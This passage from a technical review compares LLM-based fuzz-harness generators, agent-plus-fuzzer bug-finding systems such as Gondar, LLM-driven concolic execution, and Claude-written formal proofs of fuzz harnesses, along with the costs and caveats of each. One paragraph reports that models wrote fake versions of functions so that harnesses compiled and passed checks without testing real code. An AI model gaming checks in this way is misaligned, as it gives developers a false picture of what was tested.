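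These rates depend heavily on who measures them. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes PromeFuzz's filter as having raised the share of genuine bugs among its reports to 89.7%. In Lyu and colleagues' test, the share was 0.3%. PromptFuzz's own evaluation found 33 genuine bugs among 49 crashes, while Lyu and colleagues' test, which three of PromptFuzz's four developers later worked on, found 5 among 89.

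Sheng and colleagues also cite a false-crash rate of 51% for Hopper, which doesn't use a language model. Language models therefore did not create the problem, but they made it easier to produce false crashes in bulk, which maintainers have to sort through. When Sheng and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-written harnesses, 58% never replied. Those who replied worried mainly about false reports, which earlier automated tools had sent them in large numbers.

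Telling the model what a function requires before it writes a harness helps somewhat. Amusuo and colleagues had an agent read the source code and write down each function's requirements, such as the size of a buffer or the setup calls it needs. With these requirements in the prompt, 63.1% of harnesses met all of them, compared with 38.9% without. A language model graded the harnesses, with a small manual check. Total crashes fell by only 3–8%, and in a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 16 came from functions the agent had not analysed.

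### What the coverage figures leave out

Google's November 2024 post gives its largest coverage gain as a rise from 77 lines to 5,434, or about 7,000%. The project page lists the same figures for oneDNN, a library of neural-network operations, and gives the project's size as 210 lines, which covers only the code that the older harnesses compiled. A new harness can compile other parts of the library, and the lines it runs there count as gains even though the original total excluded them. The project page includes this caveat in a footnote. For usbguard, the page lists 20,979 lines as already covered out of a total of 3,564, so its percentages are not a reliable guide to how much of a project remains untested.

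A count of new lines, such as the 370,000, avoids the problem of the base, but it includes lines run during the harness's setup and cleanup, even if the target function returns at once. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the branches covered inside the target function. After an hour of fuzzing, 75% of the harnesses from the paper's best system had increased coverage there, and 12.5% had never reached the function.

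Even a harness that reaches its target may test only a small part of what the function does. Lyu and colleagues describe one for zlib, a compression library, that starts a stream and compresses the fuzzer's data. A tool that tracks which functions have been called would mark the compression function as covered. But the harness never sets the optional file header, and because it fixes the sequence of calls, no input can make the code that handles headers run.

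### Comparisons with human-written harnesses

Early harnesses were often wrong. In an evaluation cited in *When Fuzzing Meets LLMs*, GPT-4 wrote roughly 40% of its harnesses correctly, and most of the rest had basic errors such as badly initialized arguments or calls to functions that didn't exist.

Yang and colleagues gave several systems three attempts at writing a harness for each of 243 functions. To succeed, a harness had to call the real function, run for a minute without crashing and reach new code. With GPT-5-Mini, OSS-Fuzz-Gen succeeded on about 55% of the functions, and the same model with only error messages to guide it did about as well. Yang and colleagues' system, which lets the model look up definitions and usage examples as it works, succeeded on 87% of the C functions and 81% of the C++ functions.

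They also found that models sometimes wrote a fake version of a function they could not call properly, so the harness compiled and passed the checks without testing any real code. When the models had little information about the project, between 6 of 56 and 24 of 61 passing harnesses contained such fakes, depending on the model. A success rate that counts these harnesses as successes is too high.

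Sheng and colleagues compared model-written and human-written harnesses. They chose 100 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz with a record of stable coverage, hid each one, and had three tools, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, write a new one for the same function. One of the tools, QuartetFuzz, which they built, checks its harnesses by trying to make them fail before fuzzing starts. Each harness ran ten times for ten minutes each, without seeds.

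| Source of the harness | Working harnesses out of 100 | Average line coverage | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 17.7% | – |
| QuartetFuzz | 96 | 17.7% | $1.65 |
| PromeFuzz | 74 | 12.5% | $1.98 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 64 | 10.8% | $2.43 |

Failed harnesses counted as zero coverage. Averaging only the harnesses that worked gives about 17% for both OSS-Fuzz-Gen and PromeFuzz, close to the human figure, although the functions they succeeded on may have been easier. Most of their shortfall therefore seems to come from harnesses that failed.

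QuartetFuzz's tie with human-written harnesses may not mean that its harnesses are as good. The test ran for only ten minutes without seeds, and a fuzzer may never produce a valid image or web request in that time. The human-written harnesses are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

Lyu and colleagues ran a longer test, with five 24-hour rounds on 20 libraries. FuzzAgent, which starts with only the source code, covered 45% more branches than the human-written OSS-Fuzz harnesses. OSS-Fuzz-Gen covered only about half as many as the human-written ones, but Google designed it to add to existing harnesses, so testing it alone understates its usefulness. FuzzAgent's model costs averaged $3.17 per library. With a newer model, GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek V3.2, FuzzAgent covered 18% more branches and rejected 14 of 20 false crashes that it had previously accepted.

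In all three studies, the best-performing tool came from the team that ran the comparison. Bug reports that maintainers accept are better evidence, because maintainers have no stake in the tool. Maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102 bugs from FuzzAgent. Of the 42 reports that Sheng and colleagues sent to 23 projects, maintainers confirmed or fixed 29, rejected two, and had not yet decided on 11. Yang and colleagues had less success. They generated 1,854 harnesses for 11 libraries and found 15 real bugs, or about one per 124 harnesses, along with 43 false crashes.

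Human-written harnesses have faults too. Sheng and colleagues had an agent review 586 that were in use at OSS-Fuzz. It flagged 53 for mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order, and maintainers confirmed 45 of them. The agent had to read the code to see that one harness for OpenSSL had the wrong call order. Once it had corrected the harness, an ordinary fuzzer found an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's DES encryption code for more than 25 years.

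## Controlled experiments with agents and fuzzers

A better harness gives a fuzzer more code to search but reveals little about what an agent adds to the search. Few studies measure that by running a fuzzer alone, an agent alone, and both together on the same bugs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their tests were often impossible to compare. Fleischer and colleagues come closest to this three-way comparison in their test of Gondar, which competed in an early version in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge.

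### Where Jazzer stopped

Java checks every memory access, so Java programs rarely have the buffer overflows that fuzzers find in C. Many of their worst vulnerabilities come from sinks, which are calls that are dangerous when an outsider controls the argument, such as those that run a system command, open a file or load a stored object. Jazzer extends libFuzzer to Java and adds sanitizers that stop the run when an input makes a sink do something harmful. The fuzzer can therefore miss a vulnerability either by never reaching the sink or by reaching it without sending a harmful value.

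Fleischer and colleagues collected 54 such bugs in 22 open-source projects and ran Jazzer on three cores for 12 hours per harness. It reached 26 of the sinks and triggered eight bugs. They then ran it on 50 cores for 24 hours per harness, which took about 33 times as much computing and more than seven CPU-years in all. It reached three more sinks but triggered only the same eight bugs. Of the remaining bugs, it never reached 25 (46% of the total) and reached 21 (39%) without triggering them.

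Doubling the budget five times therefore produced no new bugs. On half of the targets, Jazzer reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes, so it had covered nearly all the code it could reach long before its time ran out. Fleischer and colleagues also examined the 21 bugs that Jazzer reached but did not trigger. In 18 of them, the sink needed a value that met several conditions at once or had a particular format. In two, the required value was too long for Jazzer to build piece by piece from its feedback, and in one, Jazzer had no feedback for the sink call.

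### How Gondar works

Gondar starts from a list of every call to a known sink, 8,262 across the 22 projects. It discards calls whose arguments never change, calls that the harness cannot reach, and calls that an agent judges harmless after reading the code. With GPT-5, this left 383 calls, covering 52 of the 54 bugs.

For each remaining call, an exploration agent reads the functions on one route from the harness to the sink and writes an input meant to follow that route. A debugger shows how far the run got, and the agent tries again if it fell short. An exploitation agent starts from inputs that already reach a sink and tries to trigger the sanitizer. Jazzer mutates the inputs from both agents.

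The table shows how many of the 54 bugs each configuration triggered and what it cost. Fleischer and colleagues estimated the cost of fuzzing from Amazon's cloud rates. The cost for agents without a fuzzer covers only model fees.

| Configuration | Bugs triggered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer, directed at the known sinks | 12 | $98 |
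| Agent without a fuzzer, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12 | $1 |
| Agent without a fuzzer, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | $19 |
| Gondar, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26 | $208 |
| Gondar, GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
| Gondar, GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | $148 |
| Gondar, GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar, GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 |

### What the agents contributed

The agent without a fuzzer received the source code, a tool for running the harness, and the location and type of each bug. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it triggered 16 bugs and Gondar triggered 41. Fleischer and colleagues conclude that Gondar's design matters more than the model's ability. But Gondar's model calls cost about $2,950, almost 160 times as much as the agent's, so the two differ in budget as well as design. Nobody has tested how many bugs the agent would trigger with the same budget as Gondar.

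Even the weakest agent, Flash Lite, triggered 12 bugs for about a dollar, while Jazzer triggered eight with $3,264 of computing. When Fleischer and colleagues gave Jazzer the same locations the agent had and made it favor inputs that came closer to them, it also triggered 12. Location information therefore explains part of the agent's lead over plain Jazzer, though how much it explains may vary by bug.

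Fleischer and colleagues also removed each agent in turn from the GPT-5 version of Gondar. Without the exploration agent, Gondar reached 29 sinks, the same number as Jazzer on 50 cores, instead of 42. Without the exploitation agent, it triggered 18 bugs instead of 37. In that run, Jazzer was in effect fuzzing from unusually good seeds, because the exploration agent had already written inputs that reached many of the sinks. These seeds took Jazzer from eight bugs to 18, and the other 19 depended on an agent that worked on the sink itself.

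Path traversal bugs, which let an input pick a file outside the intended folder, show why good seeds were not enough. The full system triggered eight of them, while the version without the exploitation agent triggered only two. Many of these bugs need a valid ZIP archive or Java class file. When Jazzer mutated such a file, it often broke the format, so the program rejected the input before it reached the sink.

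The agents needed few attempts to reach a sink, which is the best evidence that they were reading the code rather than searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro found an input for 53 of 88 routes through the code, and for 48 of those its first input worked. Fleischer and colleagues examined the successes by hand. In 30, the agent found what it needed in the code along the route. In the other 23, it relied on general knowledge, mostly of well-known file formats, which a person could also have supplied as sample files. Of the 35 routes it failed on, 20 involved indirect calls, where the source code does not show directly which function runs next.

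Triggering the bug took more trial and error. The exploitation agent's first input succeeded in at most 38% of attempts, but the three strongest models succeeded in 61–70% after repeated tries and brief fuzzing of inputs that nearly worked.

### Bugs that only the combination found

Team Atlanta describe one of the seven bugs that needed both the agents and Jazzer. It is in Apache ZooKeeper, where a malicious archive can make the program write files outside the intended folder. The exploitation agent recognized the type of bug and wrote archives that were almost right, and Jazzer mutated one of them into an input that triggered the sanitizer.

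To count the bugs that needed both the agents and the fuzzer, Fleischer and colleagues compared the full system with Jazzer alone and with the inputs the agents had written. Those inputs came from the full GPT-5 run, in which Jazzer was giving the exploitation agent inputs that already reached a sink, so the fuzzer contributed to the "agents alone" result. Agents run without Jazzer might have found fewer bugs, which would raise the number that needed both. But the agents had a limited number of attempts, and with more they might have corrected some near misses without Jazzer, which would lower it.

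Chance may also account for one or two of the seven, because Fleischer and colleagues do not report repeated runs, and repeated runs in *ToFu* showed a lot of random variation. Chance is less likely to explain why Jazzer on its own missed them, since Jazzer still missed them with 33 times as much computing.

A fuzzer can also correct an agent's reasoning. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agent adds its assumptions to the program as assertions whenever it decides that a piece of code is safe. A fuzzer then tries to make each assertion fail. A failure means the agent has either missed a bug or misunderstood the code.

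One example is a bug in Little CMS, a color-management library. The library keeps two records of how many color channels an image has, and an agent reading the code concluded that an earlier check forced them to agree. The agent overlooked the check's exception for one special image type. When the records disagree, nothing visibly goes wrong until a later call reads past the end of a buffer. An assertion that the records must match fails much earlier, so the fuzzer can find the mismatch before it finds an input that triggers the bad read.

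In this arrangement the agent supplies the oracle while the fuzzer searches. Luo and colleagues tested their system on two sets of known bugs with two models, and it found 34% to 370% more bugs than Claude Code, a general coding agent, and ATLANTIS, the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, 16 of which developers had fixed or confirmed.

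### Models and costs

Changing the model affected Gondar's results a little less than removing the exploitation agent did. Gondar triggered 37 to 41 bugs with the three large commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It cost $2,429 to $3,051 depending on the model, which in each case was less than the 50-core Jazzer run.

That comparison makes Gondar look too good, because the 50-core run found only the eight bugs that Jazzer had already found for $98, or about $12 each. When agents that used GPT-5 were added, they found 29 more bugs for another $2,331, or about $80 each. The $80 figure is more useful, because none of the fuzzing that Fleischer and colleagues tried found those 29 bugs.

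GLM-5, an open-weight model, triggered 35 bugs for $392. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered six more but cost $2,659 more, or over $440 per extra bug. Team Atlanta sees GLM-5's result as a sign that a good system can make up for a modest model. The much cheaper GPT-OSS-120B still triggered 29 bugs, more than three times as many as Jazzer.

A better model may also help more on some programs than on others. Lyu and colleagues got an 18% gain in coverage from a newer model. The gain came from 19 of their 20 libraries, and it was 59% on protobuf, a library for encoding data, and 42% on OpenSSL.

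### How the benchmark favors agents

Fleischer and colleagues built both Gondar and the benchmark. They planted 15 of the 54 bugs themselves, modeling them on real ones, and took 20 from the AI Cyber Challenge, whose organizers also planted bugs. The other 19 have public vulnerability records and may be the only ones that developers made by accident. A planted bug can be easier for an agent to recognize if the person who planted it had a textbook pattern in mind.

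The bugs also suit Gondar's method. All of them involve sinks, and Gondar's input includes the type of vulnerability to look for, while Jazzer has to watch for every type at once. In a review printed with the paper, the conference's program committee objected that the only fuzzer in the comparison was Jazzer and that stronger fuzzers were left out.

The most important gap concerns file formats. Across its different models, Gondar triggered 35 bugs that Jazzer missed, and 27 of these needed a structured file: 12 archives, six XML documents, and nine files in more specialized formats such as Java class files. Jazzer started with OSS-Fuzz's sample files for projects that had them and with no samples for the rest. Yun and colleagues' test on libpng showed that a fuzzer with no samples can struggle even to get past a file header. Fleischer and colleagues did not test Jazzer with a hand-picked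 set of valid files, or with a mutator that keeps an archive valid while changing its contents. Those would probably have raised its score. The run without the exploitation agent suggests that valid inputs alone would not have been enough for Jazzer to match Gondar, but it does not show how a format-aware mutator would have done.

The remaining eight of the 35 are harder to attribute to missing samples. One is the hash check in Jenkins, whose answer is in the source code. Three need several interactions in the right order, and in the other four Jazzer lacked feedback or instrumentation for the relevant call. Better instrumentation might have solved those four without a language model.

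Some of the bugs may have been in the models' training data. Fleischer and colleagues consider 32 of the 54 safe from this: the 15 they planted and 17 contest bugs that the organizers had not released before August 2025, which is after every disclosed training cutoff. The other 22 had public descriptions, fixes or demonstrations, and a similar triggering input was public for one of them. The agents' logs contain no identifiers or unusual strings from public exploits. The risk of memorization is greatest for GLM-5, which produced the study's cheapest strong result. It came out in February 2026 and its developer has not disclosed a cutoff, so it may have seen the 17 contest bugs in training.

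Java is a favorable setting for agents in general. Understanding formats helps an agent test a program that parses documents and passes the contents to a dangerous call, whereas many C bugs depend on exact lengths and memory layouts, which fast mutation handles well. Gondar's ratio of 41 to 8 may therefore not hold for other languages.

### C and C++ bugs without a fuzzer baseline

*FuzzingBrain V2* tests its system on 40 C and C++ bugs from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge. The system's agents list suspicious places in the code and write inputs to trigger the bugs. One fuzzer mutates the inputs that fail, and another searches the whole program in the background. The system triggered 36 of the 40 bugs for $1,786. Team Atlanta's system triggered 29 during the contest, and Claude Code triggered 26 when the developers ran it for comparison.

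The contest score is a weak baseline for FuzzingBrain V2, which received the one harness and sanitizer that would expose each bug and used models released after the contest. The contest systems had to spread their effort over every combination of harness and sanitizer. Claude Code received the same harness and sanitizer for each bug, plus up to two hours of human guidance, so beating it by ten is better evidence that FuzzingBrain V2's design helps.

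No arm of the experiment ran a plain fuzzer, but the detailed results give some idea of how one would have done. The background fuzzer triggered 21 of the 36 bugs, six of them in under half a minute. It used seeds written by a model, but an ordinary fuzzer would probably have found those six too.

The system found 19 bugs without the fuzzer that worked on the suspicious places and 35 without the background fuzzer. At least 14 of the 40 bugs could therefore be found by either part, so counting them as discoveries by the agents would overstate what the agents added.

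The agents mattered most on the 12 bugs that the developers had classed as hard. The full system triggered nine of these, and the version with only the background fuzzer triggered none. Without the tools that show an agent what happened as its input ran, the system triggered only one, so reading the code was not enough for most of these bugs.

One hard bug is in code that handles timestamps. The code uses the seconds value to look up an entry in a 60-entry array, so a leap second, which has the value 60, goes one place past the end. The program accepts that value only for certain historical leap seconds. After a tool showed the agent that its inputs were not reaching the function, the agent tried one historical leap second after another until one worked. The whole process took 127 rounds. The agent searched a short list of real dates rather than all possible inputs.

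The developers also ran the system on projects in current use, with a budget of about $200 for each. Their results list 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23, though the paper's abstract counts 29 in 12 projects. They did not run a fuzzer on the same projects for comparison. In a library for converting Unicode text, the existing harness called a function that allocates its own large buffer, but the bug was in a version that writes into a buffer supplied by the caller. The system wrote a new harness for that version and confirmed an overflow within 12 minutes. As with Google's model-written harnesses, the fuzzer could find the bug once it had a harness that called the right function.

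### Helping a fuzzer toward a known target

A directed fuzzer tries to reach a chosen place in a program, for example to confirm a suspected bug. *Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to make this faster. The agent adds checks to the program for conditions that must hold on the way to the bug, and a run that fails a check stops early. For example, one libpng bug can occur only in images that have a color palette, so the agent added a check for a palette at the point where the pixel data begins. That three-line change made AFLGo, a directed fuzzer, trigger the bug eight times as fast.

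Zhu and colleagues compared eight fuzzers with and without these checks on 28 known bugs, with ten 24-hour trials for each. This isolates the model's contribution better than Gondar's design because everything except the checks stays the same. But the agent always knows which bug to aim for, so the results show how much it speeds up a search, not whether it can find a bug it hasn't been told about.

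The average speedup was 41.6 times, but a few extreme cases dominate that figure. For AFL++, the successor to AFL, the average was 15.3 times but the median was only about two. Most of the difference comes from a single bug in an audio library, which AFL++ triggered 290 times as fast with the checks. For a typical bug, then, the checks helped about as much as a second machine would. AFL++ triggered all 28 bugs within a day with or without the checks. Across the eight fuzzers, there were ten cases in which a fuzzer triggered a bug with the checks that it had missed alone, and one in which the original AFL missed a bug that it had triggered alone.

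Unverified checks from the model often made fuzzing worse. On one SQLite bug, AFL++ took just under three hours without checks, about 15 hours with unverified checks, and 83 minutes with verified ones. A wrong check throws away the runs that lead to the bug. Locus therefore verifies each check by using symbolic execution to look for a run that triggers the bug but fails the check. If it finds one, the agent tries again.

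Zhu and colleagues also found seven new bugs in VLC, libarchive and libming. According to their results table, AFL++ and the directed fuzzer SelectFuzz triggered four of the seven between them within the one-day limit without the agent's checks. With the checks, AFL++ triggered the other three after about 9, 21 and 22 hours. The last two took nearly the full day, so a fuzzer without the checks might also have found them given a few more days.

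### Where the model added little

Models help least when they mutate inputs, which the fuzzer already does. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing*, connected four open models to AFL++ and had them suggest mutations. AFL++ can run more than 3,000 inputs a second, far faster than a model can respond, so it used a model's suggestion when one was ready and its own mutations otherwise. No model consistently beat AFL++ alone.

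These were older and fairly small models, and newer ones may do better. But the design also kept the models from doing most of what they are good at. They saw the bytes of an input and some background on the library, but could not read the program's code to work out what it was checking for.

*Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (2025) reports a similar result. Its system normally has a model write small programs that generate files, and a fuzzer then mutates those files. A version that relied on the model alone often ran less than 1% as many inputs, covered less code and cost considerably more.

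The benefit of adding a model also depends on the program under test. *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) describes a model-guided fuzzer that found more bugs than AFL++ in several programs. On OpenSSL's speed test, however, it covered less than 1% more code than AFL++ over ten 24-hour runs, and neither fuzzer found a bug. The speed test does a lot of arithmetic and reads almost no input, so a model's understanding of input formats is of little use there.

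On some programs, the model's advantage fades with time. *ELFuzz* (2025) uses a model to write programs that generate seeds. When AFL++ started from other tools' seeds, it never caught up on five of seven targets, including SQLite and the Python interpreter. On the other two, the JSON library jsoncpp and the regular-expression library re2, it gradually reached similar coverage, so the model only saved time.

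A modest overall loss can also hide a large loss for particular kinds of bug. ToFu still found about two thirds of its bugs without its model, but one of the model's tasks was to choose which extra sanitizers to switch on for each server. When the fuzzer ran with only its standard sanitizers, it found almost no path traversal bugs, command injection bugs, or bugs that let an attacker choose which address a server connects to. It could still generate inputs, but it no longer had an oracle to detect those faults.

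## Language models with symbolic execution and formal proof

The hybrid fuzzers of the 2010s used a solver when they got stuck. Several newer systems use a language model instead, or give an agent a solver as one of its tools. A model can get past much of what stops a solver, including library calls, text formats and long loops, but nothing guarantees that its answers are right. Machine-checked proofs can restore that guarantee, because a separate program checks every step the model writes.

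### Where solvers stall

A symbolic execution engine translates a program into constraints for a solver, and either the translation or the solving can go wrong. *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows both problems with a short C program. It reads two numbers as text, converts them to 32-bit floating-point numbers, and steps through every representable value from the first to the second. The program fails if it counts 20 values or fewer.

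With 1.00 and 1.00001 as the starting input, the program counts 84 values. The engine adds constraints on each of the 84 passes through the loop, and the solver must treat each number as 32 bits. A library function outside the program converts the text to numbers, so either a person models that function by hand or the engine treats its result as fixed. If the result is fixed, no change to the input can satisfy the constraints. KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine for C, lacks the floating-point support this program needs. Another team spent more than ten months building KLEE-Float, a version that has it.

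A language model can state in one sentence that the input must contain two numbers, in order, with at most 20 representable values between them. Near 1, neighboring values are about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so 20 steps span about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The agent that Luo and colleagues tested did this calculation, ran a short script to get the exact number, and produced an input that triggered the failure.

*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) points out that conditions on complex data structures, which are common in object-oriented languages, are also hard to express in a form that solvers accept.

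If the constraints describe the program correctly, the solver's answers are certain. Any values it returns satisfy the constraints, and if it reports that no values exist, none do. A language model can be wrong in either case. Running the program quickly shows whether an input proposed by the model works, but there is no such quick check when the model concludes that no input can reach a branch.

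Models also do badly at imitating an engine step by step. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on KLEE's output for small C programs. KLEE writes out files for the paths it explores, and on 20 test programs the model usually predicted the wrong number of files. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better, but anyone who needed the right number would still have to run KLEE.

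### An agent in place of the engine

Luo and colleagues built ConcoLLMic, which keeps the loop of concolic execution but uses a language model for most of the steps. The model first adds logging statements to the source code to record which code each run executes. One agent reads the code that ran, picks a branch that no run has taken, and writes down what an input must satisfy to take it, either in English, in program code or as a formula. A second agent looks for such an input, and can run Python scripts or call Z3, a conventional solver. ConcoLLMic then runs the program on the new input and keeps the input if it reaches the intended lines or any other new code.

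The second agent called Z3 repeatedly on woff2, a font library whose binary format has many fields that depend on one another. It rarely called Z3 on the other programs, where it mostly reasoned in words and checked its arithmetic with scripts.

ConcoLLMic can also change the conditions a program runs under. The calculator *bc* has a branch that runs only when memory allocation fails, which almost never happens in testing. The agent wrote a substitute allocation function that fails after a set number of calls, then ran *bc* with it.

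The evaluation used eight C and C++ programs and four that mix languages, such as Python with C. On the C and C++ programs, Luo and colleagues compared ConcoLLMic with four symbolic or concolic tools and with AFL++. Every tool ran five times per program on two processor cores. The older tools had 48 hours for each run. ConcoLLMic stopped after 30 minutes without reaching new code, and its runs lasted about four hours on average. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and cost about $54 per program.

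| Tool | Method | ConcoLLMic's lead in branches covered | Also found, of ConcoLLMic's 11 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLEE | Symbolic execution | 233% | 1 |
| KLEE-Pending | KLEE with a different search order | 135% | 1 |
| SymCC | Concolic execution | 130% | 4 |
| SymSan | Concolic execution | 115% | 5 |
| AFL++ | Coverage-guided fuzzing | 81% | 3 |

The range of 115–233% is therefore the gain in coverage over four tools, and only the 233% is the gain over KLEE. It was measured on only the eight C and C++ programs of the twelve, because Luo and colleagues knew of no comparable tool for the mixed-language ones.

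ConcoLLMic matched the best symbolic or concolic tool's final coverage with 31 inputs on average, in 32 minutes and for about $6. It took 69 seconds to produce each input, while SymCC generated more than 700 inputs in one minute on *bc*.

### How much of the gain is new

Some of ConcoLLMic's lead comes from code the older tools could not run. None of them could send input over the network to libsoup, a library for web requests, and the symbolic tools' partial support for C++ limited them on woff2. Several of the other programs also take command-line options, which ConcoLLMic can vary freely and the older tools handle incompletely. A few more hand-written harnesses would have given AFL++ access to some of the same code. However, ConcoLLMic also led on libmatheval, which takes only a mathematical expression as input.

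The concolic baselines are also weaker than they look. Luo and colleagues ran SymCC and SymSan alone, but Dresel, Payer and colleagues note in *It's Not You, It's Me* that developers have designed recent concolic executors mainly to work alongside a fuzzer. A hybrid of AFL++ and SymCC would have been a stronger test, and it is how people would normally use SymCC.

Training data probably explains little of the gain. Two of the programs, krep and confetti, appeared after the model's training cutoff. ConcoLLMic beat every symbolic tool on krep, but on confetti its lead over SymCC was too small to rule out chance.

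The evidence that ConcoLLMic improves on other tools is weaker for new bugs than for coverage. ConcoLLMic found 11 previously unknown bugs, of which developers confirmed or fixed nine, and the other tools missed six of the 11. But two of those six are in mixed-language programs that the other tools could not test, and a third is in libsoup. Only the remaining three, in programs that the other tools could run, are evidence that the agent searches better, and one of them occurs only in a mode that a command-line option selects. The 11 bugs are also mostly mild, with four memory leaks and three integer overflows.

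KLEE-Pending also found a bug in krep that ConcoLLMic missed. ConcoLLMic reached the faulty line but never produced the value that triggers the fault. Luo and colleagues explain that the agents work mainly from coverage information and are not directed to look for harmful values. Coverage-guided fuzzers have the same weakness, so replacing the solver with an agent does not remove it. Gondar's exploitation agent, which works on a sink after another agent has reached it, is one way to address this weakness.

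Luo and colleagues also examined 50 failed attempts on oggenc, an audio encoder. In 36% of them, the agent had picked a branch that no input could reach, for example because the compiler had left the code out. In 30%, the program crashed on a bug before reaching the target. In 24%, the agent described the constraints wrongly, and in 6% it produced an input that did not meet them, so it made more errors reading the code than solving the constraints. The remaining 4% timed out.

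On 26 small floating-point programs, ConcoLLMic covered 78% of branches on average, compared with 65% for KLEE-Float, which is specialized for floating-point code, and 38% for KLEE. ConcoLLMic took about ten times as long as KLEE-Float and cost about a dollar per program, but it did not need the ten months of work that went into KLEE-Float.

### Other ways to combine them

ConcoLLMic is at one end of a range of designs. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* lists three ways a model could help an existing engine: choosing which paths to explore, simplifying or solving constraints, and standing in for the operating system. It identifies the unpredictability of models as a primary concern.

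That concern is smallest when the model only chooses paths. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) describes KLEECopilot, which steers KLEE using a model's guesses about where a program is vulnerable. KLEE still runs the code and solves the constraints, so a bad guess wastes time but cannot produce a false result. The evaluation measures coverage and security violations separately. A model may not choose paths better than a simple rule, though. Luo and colleagues found no significant difference between letting a model choose the next input and using standard strategies such as depth-first search.

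Programs that parse structured text are a natural target for models. Tu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation*, identify three problems that reduce an ordinary concolic engine's coverage when it tests a parser. The engine picks branches without regard to the structure of the input, people have to collect well-formed seeds by hand, and the solver's answers often break the syntax. A compiler, for example, rejects a program with one misplaced bracket before any later stage runs. Tu and colleagues use a model to address these problems. Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury (2024), in *Large Language Model assisted Hybrid Fuzzing*, had already brought a model into the loop between fuzzer and concolic engine.

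*ConCovUp* (2026) applies the approach to programs that run several threads at once. Concurrency bugs often arise when two threads access the same memory in the wrong order, so the system measures how many pairs of such accesses its tests exercise. One agent works backward from an access that no test has reached and deduces the values needed to reach it, without a solver. On nine C and C++ libraries, the system covered an average of 68.1% of these pairs, compared with 36.6% for Claude Code. This gain in coverage over another agent shows that working backward from a target helps an agent, but not how the agent would compare with a solver.

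### Proofs for 239 fuzzing harnesses

Running the program can confirm that a model's input works, but it cannot confirm that no bad input exists. A proof assistant can do this by checking a proof that a person or a model writes in a formal language. Its proof checker, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model makes something up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

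In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to write proofs for software that OSS-Fuzz tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

The project turned existing fuzzing harnesses into formal statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statements cover 239 harnesses, and for every input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. A fuzzer with sanitizers detects much the same failures. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего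 ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines and the proof for a binary of 18,000 instructions at about 600,000 lines, or about 33 lines per instruction.

### Why a proof is more than a clean run

If a fuzzer draws n inputs independently and none crashes the program, we can be 95% confident that p, the chance of a single input causing a crash, is below roughly 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. If OSS-Fuzz ran a whole day's 10 trillion inputs on one harness and nothing crashed, p would probably be below 3 in 10 trillion.

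That small number covers only the inputs the fuzzer tends to generate, but an attacker can choose any input. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so even a tiny fraction of them is enormous. The formula is also a rough guide at best because real fuzzers adapt as they run, whereas a proof shows that no input causes a crash.

A proof can cover so many inputs because it does not check each input or path separately. For example, the program that counts how many of 100 characters are the letter B gives a symbolic execution engine 2^100 states. If the program then uses the count to look up an entry in a table numbered 0 to 100, a proof that the lookup is safe can rest on one statement about the loop: after k characters, the count is between 0 and k. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and it stays true because each pass raises k by one and the count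 by zero or one. After 100 characters the count is between 0 and 100, so the lookup is safe for every possible text.

Finding a statement like this, which logicians call an invariant, takes insight into what the loop does, and in a real program many invariants depend on one another. Checking an invariant is mechanical, so the model can guess freely and the check will catch its wrong guesses. In ConcoLLMic, a wrong summary of the code leads to a wasted run, and a wrong judgment that code is unreachable goes unnoticed.

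### Bugs that the proofs exposed

Trying to prove a false statement can also reveal bugs. If the table above had only 100 entries, the proof would fail for a count of exactly 100, which describes the one text that causes the error.

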